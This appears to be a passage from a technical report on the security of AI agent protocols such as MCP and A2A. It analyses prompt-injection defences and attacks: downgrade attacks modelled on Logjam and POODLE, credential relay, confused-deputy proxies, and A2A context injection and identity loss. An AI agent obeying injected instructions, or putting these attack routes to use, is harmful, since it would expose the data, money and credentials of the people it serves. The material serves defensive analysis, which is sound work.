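The simplest defence is to tell the model where each piece of text came from. Han tested this in three agent programs, each with five language models. The tests distinguished attacks the model recognised from attacks the surrounding software blocked, a difference that a success rate alone does not show.

Models refused much more often inside Hermes than inside OpenClaw or Claude Code. To test whether the Hermes warning was responsible, Han replaced it with a neutral note about a routine message from another agent. Other tests added warnings to tool descriptions and stored memories. Han concludes that labelling untrusted content markedly improves recognition of attacks. But the attacks were designed to produce a range of outcomes, so the results are better for comparing defences than for estimating risk.

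Labels can also mislead. In Mahapatra's trials, Claude shared much more when the public label was present, although nothing verified that label. A label is more reliable when the agent's software adds it based on the channel the text came through, as Hermes does. Even then, an attacker might imitate the label's format, a problem Han leaves for future work.

Researchers have also trained models to respect such distinctions. Wallace and colleagues' *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) trains a model to prioritize system instructions over the user's, and the user's over outside data. StruQ, by Chen and colleagues (2025), puts instructions and data in separate marked channels and trains the model to follow only the instruction channel. Both depend on the software assigning each text to the right role or channel. If OpenClaw presents an attacker's A2A message as a user request, even a perfectly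 trained model will give it the priority of a user request.

A task from another agent is hard to classify as either data or instructions. The records agent can't treat all A2A messages as data only, because its job is to carry out the tasks they contain. The Hermes label reflects this difficulty, because under it the model must not follow embedded instructions but should reply as it would to a colleague's request.

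### Provenance and limits on internal agents

Provenance tracking relies less on the model's judgment. *Defeating prompt injections by design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a system that separates the plan for a task from the data the task uses. As Mahapatra summarises it, CaMeL tracks where data came from and checks this before each tool call. In the records example, such a system could refuse to use the new account number in a change of bank details because the number came from an invoice, however persuasive the invoice was. Because it tracks individual values, it also avoids the main drawback of the cautious rule, under which one untrusted page taints everything the assistant sends.

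This works as long as one system controls both the data and the tool. When the assistant sends the account number over A2A, the records agent receives ordinary text without its history, unless the two agents have agreed on a way to send that history. Even with such an agreement, the records agent would have to trust what the assistant reports about where the number came from.

Defences that compare actions with the user's goal also weaken at the boundary. ClawGuard, a system by Zhao and colleagues (2026) that Han describes, derives limits from the user's stated objective before the agent reads any tool output, then enforces them on every tool call. If it treats delegation as a tool call, it could stop the assistant from delegating a change of bank details when the employee asked only for a summary. It would be much less useful at the records agent, where the stated objective is the assistant's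 message, which already contains the attacker's request.

A receiver can instead treat messages from internal agents as untrusted. iXBT connects this with zero trust, the principle that a request should not be allowed to perform a sensitive operation merely because it comes from inside the network. Syed applies the same idea to MCP servers, which should treat everything in a tool call as untrusted because a model may have chosen it under an attacker's influence. The records agent would then accept routine questions from the assistant but require separate proof before changing an account number. The company would lose some automation but keep most of the benefit of having agents work together.

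Unit 42 recommends that a person confirm sensitive actions through a channel the model can't influence, such as a fixed part of the application or a notification on the user's phone. It also suggests comparing each message from a remote agent with the original request and ending the session if the subject changes. That comparison would probably catch a share purchase during a request for news. It might miss the questions in the first demonstration, which could stay close to the subject. Signed Agent Cards would not help if the malicious agent was the one the user meant to contact.

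Confirmation is harder to arrange across A2A. A remote agent that needs authorisation can pause its task and leave the client agent to obtain it, but in this attack the client agent has been deceived. If it can answer for the employee, the pause provides no protection. The request for approval has to reach the employee by a route that neither agent controls.

The employee also has to see what the tool will do. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) analyses the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in which signed records called mandates set out what a user has authorised. Hostile text in a product catalogue, an A2A reply or a tool result can influence the agent before anyone signs the mandate. The signature then verifies, even though the user never intended the purchase. A confirmation screen should therefore show the amount and recipient from the pending tool call, not from the model's summary.

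## Downgrade to a weaker version or protocol

A confirmation screen protects the employee only if every payment has to go through it. If the payment company also accepts an older kind of request that needs no confirmation, an attacker can try to get the assistant to send that kind instead, which would be a downgrade attack.

### What counts as a downgrade

In *What's in a Downgrade?*, Alashwali and Rasmussen (2018) analysed fifteen published attacks on TLS and the protocols that use it. Typically, an attacker on the network interferes with the messages between two parties, who then use a weaker mode than the one they prefer and support.

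Let A and B be the sets of options that the two parties support, and P the options that policy allows. If the options can be ranked by the protection they give, the best one available is

best = max(A ∩ B ∩ P)

The parties have suffered a downgrade if they use anything weaker than this, and an attack if someone brought that about on purpose. Three cases test the definition:

- **An old client.** A supplier's program supports only the first version of MCP. The protection is weak, but it is the best the two sides share, so there is no downgrade. If policy forbids that version, the connection should fail.
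- **A misconfigured server.** The operator installs a new version but leaves the server preferring the old one. This is a downgrade without an attacker.
- **A blocked option.** Both sides support and prefer the stronger option, and an attacker hides it from them. Only this case is clearly an attack.

The assistant can't easily tell these cases apart, because in each one it simply finds a server that seems to offer the weaker option.

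### How attackers forced weak choices on TLS

A TLS client and server choose a version and a set of encryption methods at the start of each connection, before they share a key. In the Logjam attack, the weak choice was "export-grade" encryption, a leftover from the US export rules that also weakened SSLv2. Alashwali and Rasmussen give a simplified version:

1. The client sends a random number and a list of methods, all of them strong.
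2. The attacker replaces the list with one that contains only an export-grade method.
3. The server still supports that method for old clients, so it accepts. The attacker changes the method's name back to a strong one before the reply reaches the client.
4. The server sends weak key material and signs it together with the two random numbers. The signature doesn't cover the method's name, so a client that accepts key material of any size carries on with a weak key.
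5. The attacker works out the key while the connection is still opening.

Both sides compare the whole exchange at the end, but they protect that comparison with keys derived from the secret the attacker has just recovered, so the attacker can forge it. The attack worked even though the client never supported export-grade encryption, because the server did.

The POODLE attack exploited browsers that responded to a failed connection by retrying with an older protocol version. An attacker could keep dropping the browser's opening message until it tried SSL 3.0, which has a flaw that exposes data such as login cookies. The attacker did not alter the handshake in that last attempt, so comparing the handshake messages each side saw would not have revealed the downgrade. Engineers later added a marker that a client includes when it retries with an older version, so that a server that supports a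 newer one can refuse the connection.

In TLS 1.3, the server signs a digest of the exchange so far, including the client's list of methods and the server's choice. It signs with the long-term key behind its certificate, which stays secret even if the chosen method is weak. If an attacker has changed the list, the signature doesn't match what the client sent, and the client ends the connection. *Transcript-Bound Combiners for Downgrade-Resilient Hybrid Post-Quantum Key Establishment* (2026) traces this approach to formal work by Bhargavan and colleagues on downgrade resilience.

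An attacker could still change the client's offer to TLS 1.2, where the signature covers less. A draft of TLS 1.3 was vulnerable to this. Under the final standard, a server that supports 1.3 but receives an offer of 1.2 puts a fixed value into its random number, which the signature in step 4 covers. A client that offered 1.3 can detect the interference by checking for this value.

These protections cover only a single connection. Alashwali and Rasmussen cite measurements in which 10–40% of encrypted connections passing through a proxy offered methods known to be broken. Like the proxy, a bridge between agent protocols negotiates separately with each side, and neither MCP nor A2A requires it to report to one side the version negotiated with the other.

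### Fallback in MCP

The documentation for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) divides the protocol's versions into "legacy" (up to November 2025, with the old handshake) and "modern" (from July 2026, without it). When a modern server rejects a client's version, it returns an unsigned list of the versions it supports, and MCP includes no instruction for the client to pick the newest.

A client that supports both eras guesses the server's era from its reply to a modern request. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) has the rules for servers on the web, and Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) those for servers that the client starts as a local process. Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions*, the guide to the TypeScript development kit, adds several cases. With the kit's automatic setting, the client reacts like this:

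| Reply to the first modern request | Server on the web | Local process |
|---|---|---|
| A result, or an error that only modern servers send | Stays modern | Stays modern |
| Error 400 with an empty or unfamiliar body (web), or any other error (local) | Falls back | Falls back |
| No reply | Reports a failure | Falls back |
| Refused login, or an internal server error | Reports a failure | Does not apply |
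| The browser blocks the request under its cross-site rules | Falls back | Does not apply |

As with POODLE, a client can retry with an older version after a failure, and MCP has no marker to warn the server that the client has fallen back. But an attacker who drops a web client's messages usually causes an outage instead of a fallback. To cause a fallback, the attacker has to send an error that appears to come from the server. TLS prevents this unless the attacker controls the server or a proxy where the encryption ends, and such a proxy could already read tokens and rewrite requests. With a local process, the attacker would need to control the process or the machine.

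Browser-based clients may be an exception. Browsers give a web page much the same error for a blocked cross-site request as for a broken connection. If the kit can't tell the two apart, an attacker on the network could cut the first connection, let the next one through, and so push the client back to the old handshake despite TLS. This is an inference from the documentation, not a demonstrated attack.

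Accidental downgrades seem more likely than deliberate ones. An old gateway that doesn't recognise a modern request might return a 400 error with an empty body, and the client would conclude that the server behind it is old. According to *protocol versions*, the Model Context Protocol's guide to its Python SDK, a client falls back only when the server really predates 2026, but that is true only if nothing between the client and server produces its own errors.

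A wrong guess can also persist, because MCP recommends that clients cache a server's era and lets them keep it across restarts. A client that has wrongly cached a server as modern will fail on its first request, but if it has wrongly cached the server as legacy, everything appears to work as long as the server accepts old clients.

With the TypeScript kit's default settings, the client uses the old handshake without trying the new one, and the server accepts it. Two fully updated programs can therefore keep using the older 2025 protocol, with no attacker involved and no error message.

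### What an older MCP version gives up

How much protection a fallback removes depends on which safeguards are tied to the protocol version. Legacy versions rely on session identifiers, and Zavodchik and colleagues note that an attacker who obtains one can impersonate a logged-in user. Legacy servers can also send the client unexpected requests, which the July revision forbids. A hostile server could regain that ability by claiming to be a legacy server. TLS does not prevent this, because the attacker is the server the client chose to contact.

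MCP's login rules have also become stricter. According to Zheng and Zhang, MCP added OAuth in March 2025. The June 2025 revision required clients to state which server a token is for (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and the July 2026 revision added the issuer check. MCP now also forbids clients from using credentials issued by one authorization server with another. But software can make most of these checks whichever protocol version its messages follow, so an up-to-date client that always compares the issuer keeps that protection when it falls back to an older version.

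A client might also choose an old version on purpose. Suppose the company's gateway blocks a tool that deletes supplier records, and recognises the tool by its name in the request's header. Modern servers must reject a request whose header and body don't match, but legacy versions have no such rule. A hostile client could declare an old version, name a harmless tool in the header and ask for the deletion in the body. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore recommends that gateways which rely on these headers reject older versions and requests that declare no version. Encryption doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker needs only permission to use the gateway and a server that accepts both legacy and modern versions. The specification's warning isn't based on a reported incident.

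MCP has also tightened its rule for requests that don't state a protocol version. Under the November 2025 specification, a server that has no other way to identify the version SHOULD assume the March 2025 version. *Default missing MCP-Protocol-Version to 2025-03-26 in StreamableHTTPTransport* (koic, 2026) added this behaviour to the Ruby SDK in June 2026. Since July 2026, a server MAY make that assumption only if it supports clients from before June 2025, and must otherwise reject the request.

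A newer version isn't safer in every respect. The July revision replaced sessions with handles, strings that the client passes back so that the server can resume a piece of work. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, points out that anyone who can read or insert such a string may be able to exploit it. Zavodchik and colleagues add that the specification tells developers to verify returned state but doesn't prescribe a method. A company that upgrades from well-guarded sessions to predictable handles might lose protection, so a ranking of options has to compare their protections as well as their dates.

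Model Context Protocol (2026) announced a deprecation period of at least twelve months along with the July revision, so removals can't begin before July 2027. MCP previously had no formal removal policy, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The period covers features such as the web transport from 2024, which a client may still try if newer methods fail. The policy sets no date after which servers must refuse legacy versions.

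### Older versions of A2A

An Agent Card lists the addresses where an agent can be reached, each with a transport and a protocol version, according to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*. The example card in *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a guide on Google's developer forum, lists versions 1.0 and 0.3 at the same address, and the server needs a compatibility switch to process the older format. ADK-Rust's *adk-server 0.8.4*, a library for running A2A agents, accepts both versions and treats a missing or empty version header as 0.3.

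An attacker who controls a proxy that terminates TLS could remove the version header. One who controls a registry that distributes Agent Cards could delete the entry for version 1.0, and TLS would still deliver the altered card intact. A signature on the card would expose the deletion if the client required one. But a signature alone would not reveal that a validly signed card is out of date, so the client also needs a way to check which card is current.

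It is unclear what the attacker would gain from the older version. Clix, a company that accepts both versions, lists the main compatibility differences as method names, message structure and how results are split into pages. None of these is a security feature, so if nothing else changes, returning to 0.3 is not a downgrade under the definition above. The attacker could do more harm without changing the version, by removing the OAuth option from the card so that the assistant logs in with an API key.

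Lotfi and colleagues found eleven weaknesses in A2A 1.0, none of which is a version downgrade. But their analysis excluded most of the ways a downgrade could happen, because they assumed that every party follows all recommendations and turns on all optional safeguards, including signed cards, and they left attacks on the transport layer out of scope.

### Older documents in Agora and ANP

Agora's agents can agree on an outdated protocol document. Suppose the assistant and the compliance agent normally use a document that requires evidence with every verdict. An earlier document, which the assistant still accepts, requires only "pass" or "fail". If the compliance agent claims to know only the earlier one, the assistant may agree to use it and lose the evidence it needs to check the verdict.

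Anbiaee and colleagues describe these documents as uniquely identified and stored without a central authority. An identifier computed from the text would reveal a forged document, but it would not flag an old one, because the old document is genuine. The attacker must be the other agent or pose as it, and posing is easier where proof of identity is optional. Encryption protects the conversation from outsiders but not from a dishonest participant.

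For the same reason, the TLS 1.3 remedy doesn't work here. Logjam's attacker sat between two honest parties, and the signature in TLS 1.3 exposes that kind of tampering. But a dishonest agent can sign a false statement about which documents it supports. The assistant never learns the true contents of B in the formula, so it can enforce only its own policy, P. The formula also assumes that someone has ranked the options. But with Agora, a language model may have to judge whether an old document is good enough, and the other agent can try to persuade it to accept the document.

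ANP's negotiation layer can choose between whole protocols, so a downgrade there can move agents to a different, weaker protocol. Two agents that have proved their identities might settle on Agora, which doesn't require proof of identity for later messages. ANP's encryption and signatures should keep an outsider from altering the proposals, but a participant can still misstate what it supports, and enforcement of ANP's version hints is optional. Both the Agora and ANP attacks are untested inferences from the designs as Anbiaee and colleagues describe them.

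### A weaker route to the same records

If two protocols lead to the same resource, as in the consent failure that Zheng and Zhang modelled, an attacker can use the weaker one without tampering with a negotiation. Suppose the supplier database's MCP server requires an OAuth token to make changes, but the records agent makes the same changes over A2A for any client with an API key. Neither a version check nor TLS prevents this, because both services may already run their latest versions over encrypted connections.

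A translation that strips credentials, like the one Mahipal studied, can also create a weaker route if the receiving side accepts requests without them. The old mail servers in DROWN provided a similar weaker route in conventional protocols.

The attacker must control either text that influences the assistant's choice of route or a credential for the weaker route. An attacker with a stolen API key can contact the records agent directly. That is better described as an access control failure than as a downgrade, although the same fix works for both.

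There is little evidence that this happens in practice. Kale cites a scan from late April 2026 that found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the public internet. The figure doesn't show how many required no login, or how many gave access to data that another protocol protected more strongly.

No published study appears to have demonstrated a downgrade attack on MCP, A2A, Agora or ANP in any of these forms. Vulnerability databases may list cases that researchers have not written up, and MCP split into two eras only in July 2026. For now, concern about downgrades rests on the protocols' specifications and on past downgrade attacks against TLS.

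### Minimum versions and refusal to fall back

The simplest defence is to require a minimum version. The TypeScript kit lets a server reject legacy clients, and lets a client require the July 2026 version or remove older versions from its list. However, a client or server that supports only modern versions can't work with a legacy counterpart. A legacy client can't switch to a newer version by itself, so MCP recommends that the server list its supported versions in the error message.

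Minimum-version rules also need to be updated as new versions come out. An undated rule in MuleSoft's *Agent Network Best Practices* requires A2A 0.3 and warns that both older and newer versions may cause compatibility and security problems. A company that still enforced this rule could not use version 1.0, even though the rule was meant to keep it current.

A client could keep more compatibility by allowing fallback only with servers it has never seen use a modern version. Once it has seen a server use one, the client would refuse anything older from that server and alert the operator. This would not protect the first connection, and it would break later ones if the server's operator deliberately returned to older software. Records that a server is legacy should expire, so that the client tries a modern version again in case the server has been upgraded. A retry marker like the one in TLS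 would let servers help detect downgrades, but MCP would have to define it first.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) already forbids fallback for PKCE, the technique behind the secret that a client generates when it starts to log in. If an authorization server's published details don't mention PKCE, the client must stop, so an attacker who deletes the entry makes the login fail instead of weakening it. The rule also blocks logins through services that support PKCE but don't advertise it, which can happen because the standard for OpenID Connect's published details doesn't define that entry. The issuer check is more lenient and lets some logins continue without the issuer's name.

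### Signed negotiation and one policy for every route

Signing the list of supported versions would add little on a direct TLS connection, which already protects the list from outsiders. It would help when the list passes through a registry or gateway. The signature would have to cover every option and a date or serial number, so that nobody could delete the stronger options or substitute an old list. Clients would need to know whose keys to trust, and older clients would ignore the signature. Signing also can't stop a dishonest agent from understating what it supports.

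When two routes lead to the same records, the check has to happen at the resource. The supplier database, or a service directly in front of it, would require proof of the employee's approval for every change, whether the request came through MCP or A2A. The company first has to find all the routes, including local tools and old test servers. It then has to give each route a way to carry the proof. MCP and A2A don't provide a common way to do this.

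Routes that can't carry the proof would have to close, and some older clients would stop working. A less disruptive compromise is to allow reads through those routes but block changes. The assistant could still look up a supplier through the old records agent, but it could not replace the supplier's account number there. Bank details may be too sensitive even to read through a weakly protected route, so the company would have to decide which fields to make readable.

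## Relay of genuine messages and credentials

Closing the weaker routes to the supplier database doesn't stop a relay attack, because the attacker can use the strongest route with a genuine credential that someone else obtained. Relay attacks differ from several similar events. Suppose the assistant signs an order to pay a printing firm and sends it to the company's bank.

- **Relay.** An attacker copies the order and sends it to a second bank where the company has an account. The second bank pays too.
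- **Replay.** The attacker sends the order to the same bank again a week later, and the bank pays twice.
- **Authorized forwarding.** The company's gateway passes the order to the bank, as the assistant intended.
- **Confused deputy.** The attacker copies nothing, but persuades the assistant to sign a new order.

An attacker who sends the old order to the second bank a week later both relays and replays it. Researchers also use the two terms loosely. For example, Mahipal's "cross-protocol replay vulnerability" is a loss of credentials during translation between protocols.

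A relayed message can contain the same bytes as one forwarded with authorization. The two differ only in where the sender meant the message to go, so a receiver can tell them apart only if the message includes its intended destination and nobody can change that destination in transit.

### Lowe's attack, message by message

Ivan can deceive Bob only because the protocol's messages omit one name. Needham and Schroeder designed the protocol in 1978 (Paulson, *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, 2022). Lowe's *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (1996) leaves out the steps in which the parties look up each other's public keys, leaving three messages. Here, Bob{…} means text encrypted with Bob's public key, which only Bob can read, and N₁ and N₂ are fresh random numbers.

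1. Alice sends Bob{N₁, Alice}.
2. Bob replies with Alice{N₁, N₂}. Only Bob could have read N₁, so Alice concludes that he is there.
3. Alice sends Bob{N₂}. Only Alice could have read N₂, so Bob concludes that she is there.

In the attack, Ivan runs two sessions side by side.

| Step | Alice's session with Ivan | Ivan's session with Bob, posing as Alice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice sends Ivan{N₁, Alice} | |
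| 2 | | Ivan sends Bob{N₁, Alice} |
| 3 | | Bob replies with Alice{N₁, N₂} |
| 4 | Ivan forwards Alice{N₁, N₂} | |
| 5 | Alice sends Ivan{N₂} | |
| 6 | | Ivan sends Bob{N₂} |

Step 4 is the relay, though Lowe calls it "replaying". Alice decrypts Bob's reply for Ivan because it has exactly the form she expects from Ivan.

Lowe found this sequence with the model checker FDR, 17 years after the protocol appeared. Other researchers had meanwhile published an incorrect proof that it was secure. Lowe also used FDR to confirm that the protocol works in the other direction, meaning that if Alice completes a session with Bob, Bob has taken part.

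Lowe repaired the protocol by adding Bob's name to the second message, which becomes Alice{N₁, N₂, Bob}. In step 4, Alice now expects Ivan's name, finds Bob's and stops. Ivan can't substitute his own name, because he would have to write a new message containing N₂, which he can't learn without Alice.

FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol in a system where Alice and Bob each take part once. Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on this small one.

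Both random numbers were new in every step, but that didn't help Bob. He could use them to detect an old message, but Ivan forwarded a new one within seconds.

### A token that names no recipient

An access token has the same weakness as Bob's original reply if it doesn't name the service it is for. Suppose the company's authorization server issues tokens for two MCP servers, a document store and the invoice database. The compliance agent needs a supplier's contract from the document store. The assistant, as the bridge, simply attaches its own document-store token to the A2A task. The firm that runs the compliance agent then presents the token to the invoice database, which checks it:

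| Check by the invoice database | Token that names no recipient | Token that names the document store |
|---|---|---|
| Did a trusted authorization server issue it? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it still valid? | Yes | Yes |
| Does its scope allow reading? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it for this database? | Nothing to compare | No, so the database rejects it |

If the token doesn't name a recipient, it passes every check the database can make, and the firm reads the invoices. Naming the recipient works like including Bob's name in Lowe's repair. If the authorization server signs the token, the firm can't change the name without invalidating the signature.

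The relay works only if a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server breaks the protocol's audience rule, or if a service outside MCP trusts the same authorization server and doesn't check the audience. The example, which crosses from MCP to A2A and back, is derived from the protocols' rules and not from a reported attack.

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can also accept a token from its client without checking the token's audience, then send the same token to another service. In MCP, this is called token passthrough. The second service may assume that the MCP server has already checked the token. Its logs may attribute the request to the wrong party, which makes an incident hard to investigate. If clients can use such tokens directly with the second service, they can avoid any rate limits or monitoring on the MCP server.

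The separate token that MCP requires instead doesn't prevent every abuse of an intermediary. The same MCP guidance describes a confused deputy attack on a proxy, an MCP server that gives many clients access to another company's service:

1. The proxy is registered with the other company under one fixed client name. An employee approves the proxy, and the company's login page stores a cookie to remember this.
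2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy and sends the employee a link that starts a login for it.
3. The login page finds the cookie and skips the consent screen. It sends a code to the proxy.
4. The proxy issues a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's address. The attacker trades it for a token and uses the service as the employee.

The other company's authorization code reached the right recipient, so an audience check there would pass. The proxy used its own legitimate access for a client that the employee never approved. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) now requires such a proxy to ask for the user's consent separately for each client. The attack also relies on letting unknown clients register automatically, which MCP has deprecated but keeps for compatibility. The attack involves MCP and an ordinary web service, not a second agent protocol.

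### Three agents in a row

With A2A, the original requester's identity can be lost even when no agent passes on a credential, because each agent authenticates only the one before it. Suppose the compliance agent, working on the employee's review, asks a registry agent to look up company filings. It could send an identical message to get the filings for its own purposes. The registry agent can't tell the two requests apart, so it must either trust the compliance agent or refuse both.

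The loss matters more when a request for credentials travels back up the chain. The registry agent needs access to a protected source, so it pauses its task and asks for authorization. The compliance agent passes the request to the assistant, which shows it to the employee. The request appears to come from the assistant, and A2A gives the employee no way to verify which agent made it or how many agents passed it on. The service that issues the credential lacks this information too. If the credential travels back down the chain, a dishonest compliance agent can keep a copy and use it later. Lotfi and colleagues call this attack multi-hop identity loss.

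If the login page sent the credential directly to the registry agent, the compliance agent would not receive it, but the employee would still be approving a request without knowing where it came from.

A2A also does not define what the employee's approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) calls this omission deliberate and argues that filling the gap requires a cryptographically verifiable identity for each agent and permissions limited to the task. AGNTCY develops identity software for agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the gap it describes is consistent with the analysis by Lotfi and colleagues.

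### From 929 statements to eleven vulnerabilities

Lotfi and colleagues found the identity loss by turning the text of A2A 1.0 into a state machine, a map of the states an exchange can be in and the events (transitions) that move it between them. Language models extracted 929 statements from the specification, and people checked the results between stages. Only 283 of the statements concerned states or transitions. Most of the others covered details such as the fields a message needs. The first version built from the 283 statements had 38 states and 245 transitions, and removing duplicates left 37 states and 76 transitions. A complete run cost about $41 in model fees.

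The models then searched this map for sequences that break one of A2A's stated security goals even when every party complies fully. Five searches produced 17 candidates, and an automated check rejected one. Three of the researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand, accepted 11, set aside one duplicate and rejected four because existing rules prevented them. The reported precision of 73.3% is 11 out of 15, which excludes the duplicate.

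The paper also reports an F1 score of 84.6%. This combines precision with recall, the share of real vulnerabilities that the method found, and here it implies a recall of 100%:

2 × 0.733 × 1 / (0.733 + 1) = 0.846

But that recall can only refer to the tool's own candidates, because nobody has a complete list of A2A's vulnerabilities, so it doesn't measure how many the tool missed. The tool may have missed a few, since the same method recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions when the team ran it on 14 protocols with known state machines.

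The state machine seems to have been worth building, because when Claude Opus 4.6 was given only the specification, it proposed nine attacks in two runs and none passed the same checks.

| Stage of an A2A exchange | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Unverified skill claims; no adequate basis for trusting the keys that sign Agent Cards |
| First message | Injection into another client's context |
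| Task in progress | Updates that keep arriving after access has ended; weak integrity for results sent in pieces; conflicts between simultaneous requests; unverified notification addresses |
| Paused task | Authorization that grows beyond its original scope; identity loss over several hops; agents that wait for each other in a circle; no time limit on a pause |

Circular waiting and endless pauses can only hold up work. The other nine can expose data, corrupt it or both.

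Context injection is the closest to a relay within a single exchange. A2A groups related tasks under a context identifier so an agent can remember earlier approvals or preferences. Each task belongs to the client that created it, but a context has no owner. Suppose a rival company is also a client of the compliance agent and learns the identifier of the assistant's context. The rival logs in under its own name and starts a new task with that identifier. The compliance agent answers using the assistant's history, which may reveal confidential data. It also adds the rival's messages to that history, where they can distort later reviews.

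The rival first has to obtain the identifier. An operator can defeat the attack by recording who owns each context, but A2A doesn't require this. Model Context Protocol has addressed the equivalent risk for the handles that replaced its sessions. It forbids servers that use authorization from treating possession of a handle as proof of identity, and recommends that they store each handle with the verified user's identifier.

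An attacker can also get into the chain by making false skill claims, although this is not a relay. For example, a rogue agent can advertise expertise in compliance, receive confidential supplier documents and return an invented verdict without breaking any A2A rule. Lotfi and colleagues propose that third parties sign statements about an agent's skills, and that clients take the signers' keys from their own settings, never from an address on the agent's card. A signed statement could show that someone had assessed the agent, but not how it will behave on a given task.

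The team also built small formal models of these three vulnerabilities. Each model produced a counterexample with A2A's existing protections and no counterexample after the team added its proposed fix. The team didn't attack a running A2A service, and it leaves large-scale testing in a simulated environment to future work. The results show that following A2A is not enough to make an agent safe, but they don't show how many deployed agents are vulnerable.

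Lotfi and colleagues reported the two findings they consider most severe, context injection and identity loss, to A2A's maintainers along with the proposed fixes. They write that A2A's Technical Steering Committee has responded and is working with them on the specification. They don't report what the committee said about the severity of the findings or whether it accepted the fixes.

### An MCP hop before or after

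All eleven vulnerabilities concern A2A alone. Adding an MCP hop before the chain would let more people try to start the attack, because anyone who wrote a document that the assistant reads could try to influence the task without an A2A account, as in Syed's protocol pivoting.

An MCP hop at the end would add a check on the recipient but would not restore the employee's lost identity. Suppose the registry agent uses its own token to fetch the filings from an MCP server. The audience check succeeds because the token names that server, but the server's log shows the registry agent and not the employee.

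The server could require a token from the employee. The request would then pass back through the compliance agent, and perhaps the token would return the same way. Under MCP's audience rule, a stolen copy would work only on that server. But MCP uses bearer tokens, so the compliance agent could read filings there as the employee until the token expired. These consequences follow from the two protocols' rules, and no experiment has yet measured them.

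### Tokens for one recipient and one sender

Several existing OAuth standards each close part of the gap. *RFC 8707* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig) lets a client tell the authorization server which service it wants to reach, so the server can issue a token for that service only.

The blog den.dev describes an attack that RFC 8707 prevents. A malicious MCP server copies the login details of a genuine travel service. An employee sees the travel service's real login page and approves. The client then gives the resulting token to the malicious server, which uses it at the travel service. RFC 8707 requires the client to state the address of the MCP server it is actually connected to, so the token would carry the malicious server's address and the travel service would reject it.

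Naming the intended service in a token request doesn't help if the authorization server ignores the name and issues an ordinary token. MCP clients must name the service even when the authorization server doesn't support this, so doing so doesn't guarantee a token restricted to that service. IETF's *Resource Token Response Parameter* (2025), a draft, notes that clients have no reliable way to confirm that a token is valid for the service they asked for. It proposes that the authorization server name the service in its reply.

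A token for one recipient still works for anyone who holds it. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *RFC 9449*, describe a way to tie it to one sender as well, called DPoP:

1. The assistant creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. It proves to the authorization server that it has this key, and the server links the token to the public key.
2. With every request, the assistant sends a short signed proof. The proof contains the address, the type of web request, the time, a unique identifier and a digest of the token.
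3. The invoice database checks the signature against the key linked to the token, and checks that the address is its own.

If the compliance agent obtains the token, it can't sign a proof for it. If a dishonest document store receives a token and a proof, it can't relay them to the invoice database, because the proof contains the document store's address, which serves the same purpose as Bob's name in Lowe's repair.

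Fett and colleagues consider this more robust than restricting the audience, which they say has been too cumbersome for many deployments. But a DPoP proof doesn't cover the request body. In MCP, the body contains the tool's name and input values, and a server's tools normally share one address, so the same proof would be valid for a request to read an invoice or to delete it. TLS protects the body on a direct connection, but a gateway that decrypts the traffic could change the body without invalidating the proof.

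Binding a token to the assistant's key also prevents legitimate delegation. A compliance agent with a good reason to fetch a contract can't use the assistant's token, so it needs its own.

### Recording who acts for whom

Token exchange can supply that second token. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a service can trade a token it has received for a new one that suits the next service. In the contract example, the compliance agent would prove its own identity to the authorization server, present a token that represents the employee, and ask for a new token that only allows reading from the document store.

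The new token can identify both the employee and the compliance agent (delegation) or only the employee (impersonation). With delegation, the document store can tell who is acting and for whom. Impersonation may be convenient for an older service that supports only human users, but it hides the agent's involvement, the same information that was missing from the chain of three agents. RFC 8693 lets the authorization server choose between the two and makes evidence of the acting party's identity optional.

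A token can also grant more rights than the client needs. If a client requests one token for several services, every permission applies at every service. For example, if the assistant needs only to read invoices and write documents but requests "read" and "write" for both the invoice database and the document store, it is requesting four rights instead of two. Two separate tokens would avoid this.

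The exchange doesn't normally cancel the original token, and revoking that token later doesn't automatically revoke the new one. Jones and colleagues also warn that if the authorization server doesn't authenticate the party requesting the exchange, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others.

Crossing company boundaries is harder still, because the authorization server has to decide whether another firm's agent may act for the employee, and RFC 8693 sets no rules for that trust. McGuinness (2026) adds in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards have no consistent way to represent the acting party across different kinds of token. One company's service may therefore be unable to interpret a record that another company's server wrote correctly. The draft proposes a common format.

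### Single-use values and short lifetimes

The remaining remedy is to limit how long or how often a credential works. In DPoP, the receiving server must accept a proof only for a limited time, preferably seconds or minutes. It can also store each proof's identifier and reject any proof whose identifier it has already stored. This is difficult when many machines answer at the same address without sharing their records.

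A dishonest user can get around the time limit by signing proofs in advance with future dates. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on a bank computer and takes them elsewhere to avoid the bank's controls. The server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value that the server recently issued.

These measures work well against replay but much less well against relay, as Ivan's use of two fresh numbers shows. A compliance agent that receives a bearer token valid for one minute can forward it within a second. The short lifetime limits what the agent can do, but a single request may be enough to copy an invoice.

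### What MCP and A2A require

The MCP column below applies only to servers on the web that use MCP's optional login system. The A2A column follows from the changes Lotfi and colleagues propose for version 1.0 and from A2A's practice of specifying login methods separately in each Agent Card.

| Remedy | MCP, July 2026 revision | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for one recipient (RFC 8707) | Required of clients and servers | Not required |
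| Tokens bound to the sender's key (RFC 9449) | Not in its list of standards; it uses bearer tokens | Not required, though a card can demand mutual TLS for the connection |
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | Not in its list of standards | Not required |
| Single-use values and short lifetimes | Short-lived access tokens recommended; some refresh tokens must change with use | Depends on the login method |

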